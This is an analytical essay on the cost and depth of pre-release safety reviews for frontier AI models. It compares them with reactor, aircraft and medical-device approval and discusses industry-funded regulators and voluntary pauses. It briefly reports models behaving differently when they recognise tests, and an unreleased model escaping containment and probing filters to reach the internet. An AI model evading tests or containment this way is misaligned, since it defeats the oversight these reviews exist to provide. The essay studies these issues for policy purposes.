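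The revenue figure has weaknesses too. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it calculates annualized revenue, which companies usually estimate by extending a short period's sales to a full year. The figure also covers everything the company sells, including access to older models. Few developers are as large as OpenAI. For one with $500 million in revenue, spending $384 million a year on reviews would take more than three-quarters of that revenue.

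It is also far from clear that a model needs 200,000 hours. A test aircraft can make only one flight at a time, but testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, have software score many of the results and, increasingly, have other AI models do some of the work. That should reduce the staff and time required. But some work has to happen in sequence. Reviewers need to learn how a system behaves before they can design good experiments, and 1,250 people who have just received a model cannot learn that 100 times as fast as 12 people could.

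More hours of review would also help less if the methods are poor. The FAA had detailed written standards for most of the 787, whereas standards for testing frontier models are only beginning to develop. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and judge the upper two infeasible for now. At the highest level, which no number of staff could deliver today, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

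### Reactor, aircraft and model side by side

The table below compares the AP1000 reactor and the 787 with a hypothetical frontier model. The model has the Opus line's release interval, Opus 4.1's service life and OpenAI's revenue, and its review is as large as the FAA's review of the 787 but is completed within 30 days. We assume round figures of 40 years for a reactor's operating life, 25 years for an aircraft's and 100 million users for the model. The effort and costs cover only the regulator, and the headcount for the reactor's review is based on the same $300 an hour.

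| Measure | AP1000 reactor | Boeing 787 | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review effort | $55.4 million | 200,000 hours, or $60 million | $60 million (assumed) |
| Review time | 8.4 years | 8.4 years | 30 days (assumed) |
| Full-time reviewers | About 11 | About 12 | 1,250 |
| Time on sale, or as newest model | 20 years so far | 15 years so far | 57 days |
| Life of one unit, or service life | 40 years | 25 years | 12 months |
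| Units or users | 2 US reactors | 1,322 aircraft | 100 million users |
| Review cost per year on sale | $2.8 million | $4.0 million | $384 million |
| Review cost per year in use | $1.4 million | $2.4 million | $60 million |
| Review cost per unit or user | $27.7 million | $45,000 | 60 cents |
| Review cost as share of price or revenue | 0.16% | Under 0.05% | 0.8% |
| Review time as share of time on sale | 42% | 56% | 53% |
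| Review time as share of time in use | 21% | 34% | 8% |

The three reviews cost nearly the same, so the cost ratios differ almost entirely because of what the cost is divided by. Per year on sale, the model's review is the most expensive, at 96 times the aircraft's. Measuring by service life reduces that to 25 times. Per unit, the order reverses, with the reactor's review costing about 600 times as much as the aircraft's and the model's costing less than a dollar per user. As a share of revenue, the model's review is again the most expensive, but it takes less than 1%.

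Ranking by review time gives a different order. As a share of the time a model stays the newest in its line, a 30-day review would be about as long as the 787's review was as a share of the aircraft's time on sale so far. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had only one week to test Opus 4.6, or 10% of the 70 days it was the newest model in its line. A review that took up the same share as the 787's would have lasted 39 days.

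That comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI industry, because Boeing was still designing and building the 787 for most of the 8.4 years. Certification flight tests took about 16 months, or 9% of the aircraft's time on sale. The testers of Opus 4.6 therefore had about as long with a nearly finished product as the FAA did, relative to product life. But they had to find its faults in a week, and a shorter product life does not make faults easier to find.

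## Making one review serve several models

Testers who have one week with a new AI model can test it more thoroughly if earlier tests have answered some of their questions. The FAA saved work this way on later versions of the 787. Reviewers could reuse evidence from earlier models, approve some future changes in advance, or examine the developer and rely on that examination whenever it releases a model. The work saved depends on how much successive models have in common, which is harder to establish for a trained model than for an aircraft.

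### Carrying evidence forward

Suppose that a full review takes effort e, and that a share s of its evidence stays valid for each later model. The first model needs the full review and every successor needs only the rest, so n models take a total effort of

e (1 + (n − 1)(1 − s)).

With s = 0.8, eight models take as much work as 2.4 full reviews. The average work per model can't fall below a fifth of a full review, however many models the developer releases, because each model still needs a check of what is new.

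The saving would help most with staffing. If 80% of the evidence carried over, a review as large as the 787's would take 250 people instead of 1,250 to finish in 30 days. But the authority would need the other 1,000 people whenever a model differed too much from its predecessor, and it could hardly hire them for just one month.

Reviewers also have to find out which evidence still holds. An aircraft manufacturer can list the parts it has changed, though the 737 MAX showed that such a list can leave out an unchanged part with a new and more dangerous role. Developers of frontier models have no comparable list, because training can alter practically all of a model's weights at once, and nobody can tell from the weights which earlier findings still hold. Reviewers have to infer that from new tests, which reduces the effort saved by reusing the earlier review.

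### The European rule for similar models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a detailed rule for reusing evidence. Developers of the most advanced models can follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before putting a model on the market, they assess its "systemic risks", which include biological attacks, large cyberattacks and loss of control over the model, and decide whether each risk is acceptable. Some of these duties do not apply if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

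The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the conditions a reference model must meet. The model must have passed the full assessment, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report on it. A model already on the market when the code came out in July 2025 can also qualify. In both cases the developer must know the model's design, abilities and safeguards well, and must have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

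The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of its general abilities and of the abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
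3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that it is greater.

If the model qualifies, the developer does not have to bring in outside evaluators before release or give them free access for further research afterwards. It can also skip the public summary of its report and the six-monthly updates that the code otherwise requires for a developer's most capable models. It must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

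These terms suit a smaller or cheaper version of a model that the developer has already assessed. They seldom suit the next flagship, because developers build flagships to score higher. Even if a new flagship is no better at biology than its predecessor, it could fail the second condition for biological risk because its general abilities have improved. The rule therefore saves the least work on the models that need the most review, which is sensible for safety but gives little relief to a developer that releases a stronger model every two months.

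The code's rules for reducing review work on flagship models are vaguer. Developers need not repeat earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", and they can cover several models in one report if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others. But the European Commission's text defines "appropriate" only in general terms, so the developer initially decides how much to reuse.

The rule seems to prevent small changes from adding up unnoticed. A model that skipped parts of the assessment has not completed the full process, so presumably it cannot serve as the reference for the next model. Each new model is then compared with a fully assessed one, whereas the 737 kept old features through a dozen derivatives. The exception for models from before July 2025 weakens the rule, because those models can serve as references even if nobody assessed them under the code.

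A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if researchers discover a danger in it. The developer then has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. At the recent pace, Anthropic would release about three more Opus models in that time, and many customers might have stopped using the unassessed model before the missing tests were finished.

Anthropic has also reasoned from a more capable model to less capable ones outside the EU's rules. METR (2026) reviewed a section of the company's February risk report that considers whether Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model" could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. One argument can cover many models this way if the risk grows with general capability, but a weaker model with poorer safeguards could be more dangerous in practice.

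### Reusing the argument

A developer can also keep the structure of a safety case and replace the evidence. The example in Buhl and colleagues uses an inability argument, in which the developer argues that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The developer decides which abilities would be dangerous, sets a red line for each, and presents tests in which the model stays below every line. For the next model, the developer can keep the red lines and the reasoning behind them and supply only new test results.

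Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have published templates for safety cases, including one on cyberattacks. METR (2025) offers a template for a safety framework, the company-wide policy on which a developer can base its safety cases. The template contains sample wording, blanks to fill in and a section on similarly safe or safer models.

A template saves work until a model crosses a red line. The inability argument then no longer holds, and the developer has to show instead that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its dangerous abilities. That takes different tests and often different experts. In the example with eight models, if the fifth crosses a line and needs a full review, the total rises from 2.4 full reviews to 3.2, and the extra work comes all at once. An authority can't predict this jump from an average value of s.

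Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that each safety case has to fit its own system and setting. They therefore oppose a proposal to turn such arguments into fixed standards. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document only confirms a decision the company has already made. They also criticise a published cyberattack argument that cites test results for a claim without explaining why the results support it. Every safety case written from a template with that gap will have the same gap.

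### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical device software that manufacturers retrain on new data. A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the agency, which could make frequent retraining impractical. The FDA now lets a manufacturer include a "predetermined change control plan" in its submission for the device. The current advice is in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

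According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the agency recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- the methods by which it will develop, validate and introduce them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The manufacturer of a hypothetical program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it every three months on images from new types of scanner. The manufacturer would promise to test each version on 2,000 scans never used for training, and to release it only if it catches at least 94% of strokes and raises no more false alarms than before. The plan would also state what could go wrong, such as worse results on older scanners, and how the manufacturer would detect it.

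The FDA reviews this plan along with the original device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The manufacturer must still meet the agency's requirements for labelling and quality control. The stroke program's new versions would not need separate approval, but the manufacturer could not use the plan to add a feature that diagnoses tumours.

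The law behind these plans also limits how far changes can accumulate. Many devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan.

Assessing a plan also takes effort. Suppose it adds 30% to the first review, and each later change would otherwise need a review a fifth as large as the first. The plan then saves effort overall only if the manufacturer makes at least two changes.

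The main danger is that the promised tests miss a problem. A retrained stroke program could pass on the 2,000 scans and still do worse for a group of patients who are rare in those scans. The FDA would not have examined that version before hospitals used it, so the safety of every later version depends on how well the agency judged the tests at the start.

A new general-purpose model fits this scheme poorly. A medical device has a stated intended use, and the planned changes stay within it. People use a frontier model for purposes its developer never considered. The developer can describe how it will train the next model but cannot reliably list what that model will be able to do, so it cannot specify the changes the regulator is supposed to approve.

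Test scores also mean different things in the two cases. If a new version of the stroke program catches more strokes without raising more false alarms, it is both more useful and safer. A frontier model that scores higher in virology is more useful to scientists but may also be more useful to someone who wants to make a pathogen. A plan for frontier models would therefore need upper limits on some abilities, much like the red lines in a safety case. The developer would find out only during or after training whether the new model stayed within them.

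Advance approval could work better for changes to an existing model. A developer might get permission to update its filters, connect the model to certain tools or fix minor faults, provided each new version passes a fixed set of tests. The margin for improvement that Buhl and colleagues build into their safety case serves a similar purpose.

The EU's code adopts part of this idea but does not provide for approving changes in advance. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would fail, and outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. If it then deliberately changes the model in a way that seriously undermines that case, it must complete a new assessment before offering the changed version.

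### Approving the developer

When products change quickly, a regulator can supervise the company that makes them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that US law should do this for frontier AI. Regulators can concentrate on a drug itself because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug company, because hundreds of millions of people may depend on systems that attackers constantly try to subvert.

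Short product lives also make it necessary to decide when a model counts as new. Developers often make a system by training an existing model further, combining several models or adding software around one. If every small adjustment counted as a new model, the paperwork would be unworkable, but a looser definition could easily miss an important change. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a form of reporting that doesn't depend on whether the developer calls a model new. At regular intervals, the developer would report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, and the tests it used. Between these reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

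Some dangers also lie outside any single model. A foreign government could steal a secret training method, or an employee could sabotage a safety system. A highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons could work with a weaker model that has it. Reviewers who assessed the two models separately might find both acceptable.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to, for example, companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. Companies might split up to stay below the limit, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one. A more serious objection is that smaller companies may eventually build dangerous models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this.

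They also do not propose that the government approve developers. Their framework could include anything from disclosure requirements to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive, and they don't say which is best. One possible form is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. According to the legal website Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering one for AI. In the version Lawfare describes, all frontier developers would have to follow the body's rules, and could appeal first to the supervising agency and then to a federal court.

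Regulators or investors who rely on a company's procedures need someone to check those procedures. Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits of how a company guards its models, uses them internally and makes decisions about safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan both contributed to the proposal, so it is not fully independent support for their view. Auditors would periodically examine in depth what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an additional review, and software would continuously monitor what changes from day to day.

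Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them failed, rather than after a fixed term, as a reactor certificate does. For example, an auditor who found that a filter stops requests for nerve agents would record the versions of the filter and the model, and the finding would lapse if the company replaced either.

Audits of this kind could spread much effort over several models. Suppose that a company's yearly audit takes as much work as one full model review, and that each release needs a check a fifth as large. A developer with 6.4 releases a year would then need the equivalent of 2.3 full reviews. If it released models twice as often, it would need 3.6, compared with 12.8 if every model had its own full review.

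OpenAI's embedded assessors have a counterpart at Anthropic. The company announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The six evaluators have company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Outsiders benefit less from such access if they cannot see what the evaluators found. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a parliamentary committee that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Payment is another problem. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own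 independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

One objection to approving developers is that a company can follow sound procedures and still produce a dangerous model. Nobody fully understands how training gives a model its abilities, so good management cannot guarantee a safe one. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case show that the system is safe enough. Evidence that the developer used the best available tests does not establish this by itself.

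The reply is that tests of a finished model cannot guarantee safety either. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and that tests before release are only part of the case for their safety. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. For instance, tests of the final version could not have caught the incident involving Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

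Both points are sound, and together they favour reviewing the company and doing a smaller check of each model. European aviation already does both, as a manufacturer with an approved design organisation still needs a type certificate for each new type. The company review can shorten the check on a model but cannot replace it when a single failure could be catastrophic.

Companies also change. According to the advocacy group ARI, three leading developers have walked back or worked around their safety commitments in the past two years. An audit that relied on those commitments would have become outdated even if the developer had released no new model.

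### How far evidence carries over

The case for reusing evidence is weakest when a successor can do things that its predecessor could not. An older model's failure on a test does not show that a newer model would fail it. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI's time horizon on its mostly software-related tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, the horizon grows by 43% over the 57 days between recent Opus releases. This industry-wide trend is a poor guide to any particular pair of models, but it suggests that evidence of inability will often be out of date within a few releases.

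Progress may also be accelerating. White's letter repeats METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. If so, two months of progress now changes a model about as much as four months did then. The reusable share can therefore fall even if the developer keeps the same release schedule.

A test also has a limited lifetime, because once models pass nearly every task in it, evaluators can no longer use it to tell which model is more capable. If the hardest tasks in a new test are eight times as long as the current time horizon, models will complete half of them after three doublings, or about 11 months. Making those tasks 16 times as long as the current horizon would extend the test's life by only another 3.6 months. Longer tasks also take more work to prepare. The best public models now reach a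 time horizon of 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and a skilled person needs more than three working days to complete a task of that length once for comparison.

An outdated test can make a dangerous model look acceptable under the EU's rule for similar models. If the new model and the reference model both score 100%, the new one has scored no higher, but it may be far more capable. The code is meant to prevent this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a safety margin for uncertainty. Developers must also update their reports if something new seriously undermines the validity of earlier tests. The rule works only if somebody notices that a test is no longer informative and has a better one ready.

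A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, which Apollo Research calls evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that both models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But the system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness. A similar score is therefore weaker evidence that the newer model behaves as intended, though a reviewer who compared only the scores would conclude that little had changed.

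### What would justify a given share

The value of 0.8 in the first example was an assumption. A better estimate would divide the review into parts and ask how much of each part carries over. The shares below are invented, but the last column lists the kind of evidence that a reviewer should demand:

| Part of the review | Share of effort | Carries over | Evidence that would justify reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
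| The company's security and decision-making | 25% | 90% | A recent audit, and no important change in staff, policies or systems since |
| Design of tests and test software | 25% | 70% | The tests still distinguish between models, and developers have not trained on them |
| Filters, monitors and other safeguards | 20% | 50% | New attacks succeed no more often with the new model than with the old one |
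| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | 20% | 0% | None for a more capable model, which needs new results |
| Results of tests for deception and similar behaviour | 10% | 0% | None after substantial new training |

With these figures, s is 0.5, and eight models take as much work as 4.5 full reviews instead of 2.4. Even if everything in the first three rows carried over, s would be only 0.7. A reviewer could reach 0.8 only by reusing some of the old test results, which are the least reliable evidence about a stronger model.

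Developers could check such estimates against the test results they already have for many pairs of successive models. An independent reviewer could look only at the older model's results in each pair, predict which findings should still hold for the newer one, and then compare those predictions with the newer model's actual results. For future models, reviewers could repeat a random sample of the work they had planned to reuse.

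If reviewers recheck a sample of 50 findings and none has changed, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of such findings fail to carry over. This assumes that the findings are independent, but one change in training could invalidate many of them at once, so the sample should cover several pairs of models.

The acceptable failure rate depends on the possible harm. Suppose reusing a finding saves 20 staff-weeks, or $100,000 at $5,000 a week. If a wrong finding would lead to $500,000 of harm, reuse pays as long as the chance of error is below 20%, and about 15 successful repeats are enough to show that. If it would lead to $50 million of harm, the chance of error must be below 0.2%, and reviewers would need about 1,500 successful repeats. No developer has released nearly enough models for that many independent comparisons, so when the possible harm is that large, it makes more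 sense to rerun the test on each new model.

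## How much review companies and governments will sustain

Whether a review stays thorough over the years depends on who pays for it and how often. When a mistake could be catastrophic, reviewers have to repeat their tests on every new model, and someone has to pay each time. A government that sets up such a review can later cut its budget or shorten its deadlines, and a company that reviews its own models can do less testing.

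### Who pays, who waits and who benefits

US reactor vendors pay for their own reviews. The NRC bills applicants for every hour its staff spend on their submissions, and by law it must recover nearly all of its budget, apart from certain exclusions, from the companies it regulates. The FAA gets most of its money from aviation taxes and general public funds, so passengers and taxpayers paid for most of the 200,000 hours it spent on the 787. Nobody has settled who would pay for reviews of AI models.

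Review delays the new product for customers and the revenue for its developer. Some people gain from the delay, such as the makers of older stents and the trusted partners in the US framework. But most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have been harmed, and they rarely learn that a review protected them.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that when a few companies bear the cost of a rule and the whole public shares the benefit, the rule usually passes only after a scandal or crisis. US drug law fits this pattern. *Certified Safe* recounts how a liquid medicine containing a poison killed more than 100 people in 1937. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of a drug's safety before selling it, but gave the FDA only 60 days to reject the drug. After the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mainly outside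 the United States, Congress extended the period to 180 days.

Support for review can also fade. Congress tightened aircraft certification after the two 737 MAX crashes, but two years later it exempted two newer versions of the aircraft from one of the new rules.

### Frequent reviews and rare ones

If every release were reviewed, a developer that releases a flagship model every 57 days would go through about 13 reviews in a two-year Congress. By comparison, the NRC has certified seven reactor designs in roughly three decades. Each review gives the applicant another reason to complain and its allies in government another chance to act.

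Suppose every review has a 2% chance of starting a dispute that ends with weaker rules. The rules then have an 87% chance of surviving seven reviews, the number the nuclear regulator completes in 30 years. They have a 77% chance of surviving 13 reviews, and a 27% chance of surviving ten years of reviews at the AI developer's pace.

The 2% figure is invented, and the chance is unlikely to stay constant. Frequent reviews can become routine as reviewers get faster and the company plans its launches around them. Reviewing often also finds more problems, which may win the reviews supporters. Rare reviews can be bigger events, with more money at stake in each.

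Reactor reviews are rare, but that has given them little protection from political pressure to lower their cost. In 2024 the US Senate passed the ADVANCE Act by 88 votes to 2. The act required the NRC to charge developers of advanced reactors a lower hourly rate, which has been $148 instead of $318 since October 2025. The agency interprets "advanced" broadly, so many new designs should qualify.

The reviews take as many hours as before, and taxpayers presumably cover the difference. If the same fee discount had applied to the whole AP1000 review, Westinghouse would have paid about $26 million instead of $55.4 million, a saving of less than 0.1% of the price of the two Vogtle reactors.

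President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to set binding deadlines. The agency must decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months, a limit meant to be enforced by capping the fees it can collect. The AP1000's review took about 11 people 8.4 years. Doing the same work in 18 months would take about 62 people. The order called for staff cuts overall but allowed more people for licensing new reactors.

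The order also directed the NRC to reconsider its assumptions about the harm from low doses of radiation. The complaint about slow reviews had grown into a challenge to the safety standards.

The order criticised the agency partly because only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Review fees were too small to explain that, but even a regulator that rarely reviews anything can get much of the blame when an industry builds so little. Opposition to reviews of AI models would probably arise much sooner.

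### What a delay takes from a model's earnings

In June 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed an AI agency modelled on the nuclear regulator. Blake Scholl, who runs the supersonic aircraft company Boom, objected that a deep review would use up the time in which a model earns money and let rivals pull ahead.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote later that month, in an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, that developers recover much of the enormous cost of a frontier model in its first few months on the market. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay leaves the developer less time to earn its money back.

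A delay costs a developer more if its competitors don't have to wait too. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns that back at a steady rate over 91 days, after which rivals make it obsolete. If the rivals keep to their original release dates, a 30-day review removes a third of the revenue. If everyone's releases move back by 30 days, the developer still gets its full 91 days, and its loss is mainly the interest on its investment, about $29 million at 7% a year, or 0.6% of the development cost. Ball's argument is therefore strongest against a review that some competitors can avoid.

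Chinese developers are the obvious candidates. In July, one of them, Moonshot, unveiled a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A permanent 30-day review would reduce that lead by 8% to 16%, but only once. A review as long as the AP1000's would eliminate the lead, because it would last many times longer. Scholl is plainly right about that, but an agency could have the NRC's powers without working as slowly.

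Ball wrote in response to US government intervention. That June, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal reports that both companies called the demands excessive. The government then allowed Anthropic to serve about 100 listed American companies and agencies, according to Evans (2026).

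Ball objected as much to the uncertainty as to the delay. He had already described the White House's handling of Mythos as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" (quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*). In his essay *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), he complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. He also doubts that anyone would build $100 billion data centres to serve only 100 approved customers.

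A fixed and published review would address much of this objection. A developer that knows it must wait 30 days can book servers and schedule marketing around that date, which it can't do during a ban of unknown length. Under such a ban, it also doesn't know which safety work would let it release sooner.

### Letting the hazard set the depth

Khanna's choice of model implies that AI can be dangerous enough to need the kind of regulator that reactors have. Regulators scrutinize nuclear plants closely because of the harm an accident could do, and they wouldn't inspect one less carefully because its owner planned to replace it soon. When a single event could cause the harm, product life drops out of the best-depth formula, so a shorter life doesn't justify less review.

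*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) also cites the nuclear regulator as a precedent. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, wants a commission that can investigate companies, demand reports from them, fine them and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He leaves open whether it should license models. He suggests that its rules should generally take account of costs and benefits, which would make the losses from delay hard to ignore. But under that analysis, a model would not count as safer just because its successor was two months away.

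*Certified Safe* lists "minimizing regulatory overhead" among the five main challenges for its aviation-style approval system. It proposes limiting the burden by covering only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. It predicts that few models will exceed this threshold because training one costs so much. Since the threshold may still cover some safe models, the paper recommends research into better ways of choosing which models to review and into reducing the overhead. It ranks both as less urgent than improving the tests.

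That answer looked better in 2024 than it does now. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, but those few release new ones often. The order of priorities still makes sense, because a quick review with poor tests would save time without making anyone much safer.

Some developers accept that hazard should determine how much review a model gets. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a computing threshold, with an agency like the FAA able to block a release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up any of those dangers. Under his proposal, the government could not use its power to block releases for any other purpose.

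Such a rule may be easier for a large developer to tolerate, since the same reviews would take a much larger share of its smaller rivals' revenue. Amodei's support is therefore weak evidence that the whole industry could afford the reviews, whatever his motives.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

US stockbrokers are regulated by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that they fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a similar arrangement for frontier AI. Under his plan, companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Testing would be voluntary at first. Once the process had been shown to work, it would become mandatory for any model released in the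 United States.

Claims Journal reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a government version. Industry would pay for specialists and computing power.

If the body charges developers a share of revenue instead of a fee for each review, they can't save on review by releasing fewer models, and small developers pay much less. The company in the earlier example has $50 billion in revenue and $384 million a year in review costs. If it pays for each review, it can save half of that by releasing half as many models. If every developer instead pays 0.8% of its revenue, the company pays about the same but saves nothing by releasing fewer. A company with $500 million in revenue and the same reviews would pay $4 million instead of $384 million.

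A yearly levy also gives companies fewer occasions to dispute what they pay, because they would argue about the rate when the review body set its budget rather than every time a model was ready. They would still have a reason to complain about delays, and the body would need reserves for years with unusually many releases.

The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a body funded by industry may go easy on the companies that pay it, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The article, whose three writers include two who held senior AI posts in the US government, would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. It also points out that developers now decide, release by release, what outside testers may see. An industry body without a right of access would depend on developers in the same way, however much money it had.

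Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that a president who disliked an AI agency's reviews could replace the person in charge. A Supreme Court decision in June put every federal agency except the Federal Reserve under the president's control, and Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Senator Bernie Sanders wants development to pause until a new cabinet department exists, and Senator John Thune wants an office that can block a model's release, but the president could replace the head of either one.

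Gadinis prefers the system used in accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and private auditors check each company against them. The board's full-time members have no ties to the firms they set rules for. This system might protect the depth of review from a change of president, but only if somebody makes companies submit to the audits. Accounting standards became widely used because governments required them.

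### The delays that developers chose

In the second half of 2026, the two leading developers held back some of their own work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training in August after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. The company paused again on September 20, when a research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

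Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delays did not follow an incident. Amodei announced them on November 30 in an essay calling for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some frontier training, from August 18 | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, from September 20 | 11 days, to October 1 |
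| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model for research on improving AI | 14 days |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |

The six-week delay is longer than the 30 days of access in the US executive order, and Amodei calls it "very substantial". Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees, including some of its senior researchers, to safety and security, and has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. A leading developer can evidently bear a delay of several weeks and use it productively.

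Postponing training is easier for a company than holding back a finished model. Anthropic can keep selling its existing models while it waits, and it has not yet spent the money to train the new one. Its pause in general releases is more like a mandatory review, because both keep finished products from customers.

Companies can also choose a convenient moment to pause. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Shortly before its September pause, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). There is no evidence that either company paused for such reasons, but a regulator's deadline would apply whether or not the timing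 suited the company. A company can also end its own pause whenever it likes.

Competition limits how long an AI company will wait on its own before using a new model to help build the next. Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, though it calls this an experiment and may extend it. The newspaper attributes the difference to investor pressure. Anthropic had gone public that month, and its shares had briefly fallen below their initial price.

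Amodei argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that coordination would give companies time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of improvised pauses. So these voluntary delays are probably shorter than companies would tolerate if their rivals had to wait too, though they may be longer than less worried companies would tolerate.

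A tolerable delay may also achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers Anthropic's steps inadequate. His group's forecasters estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Smaller experiments continue during the delay.

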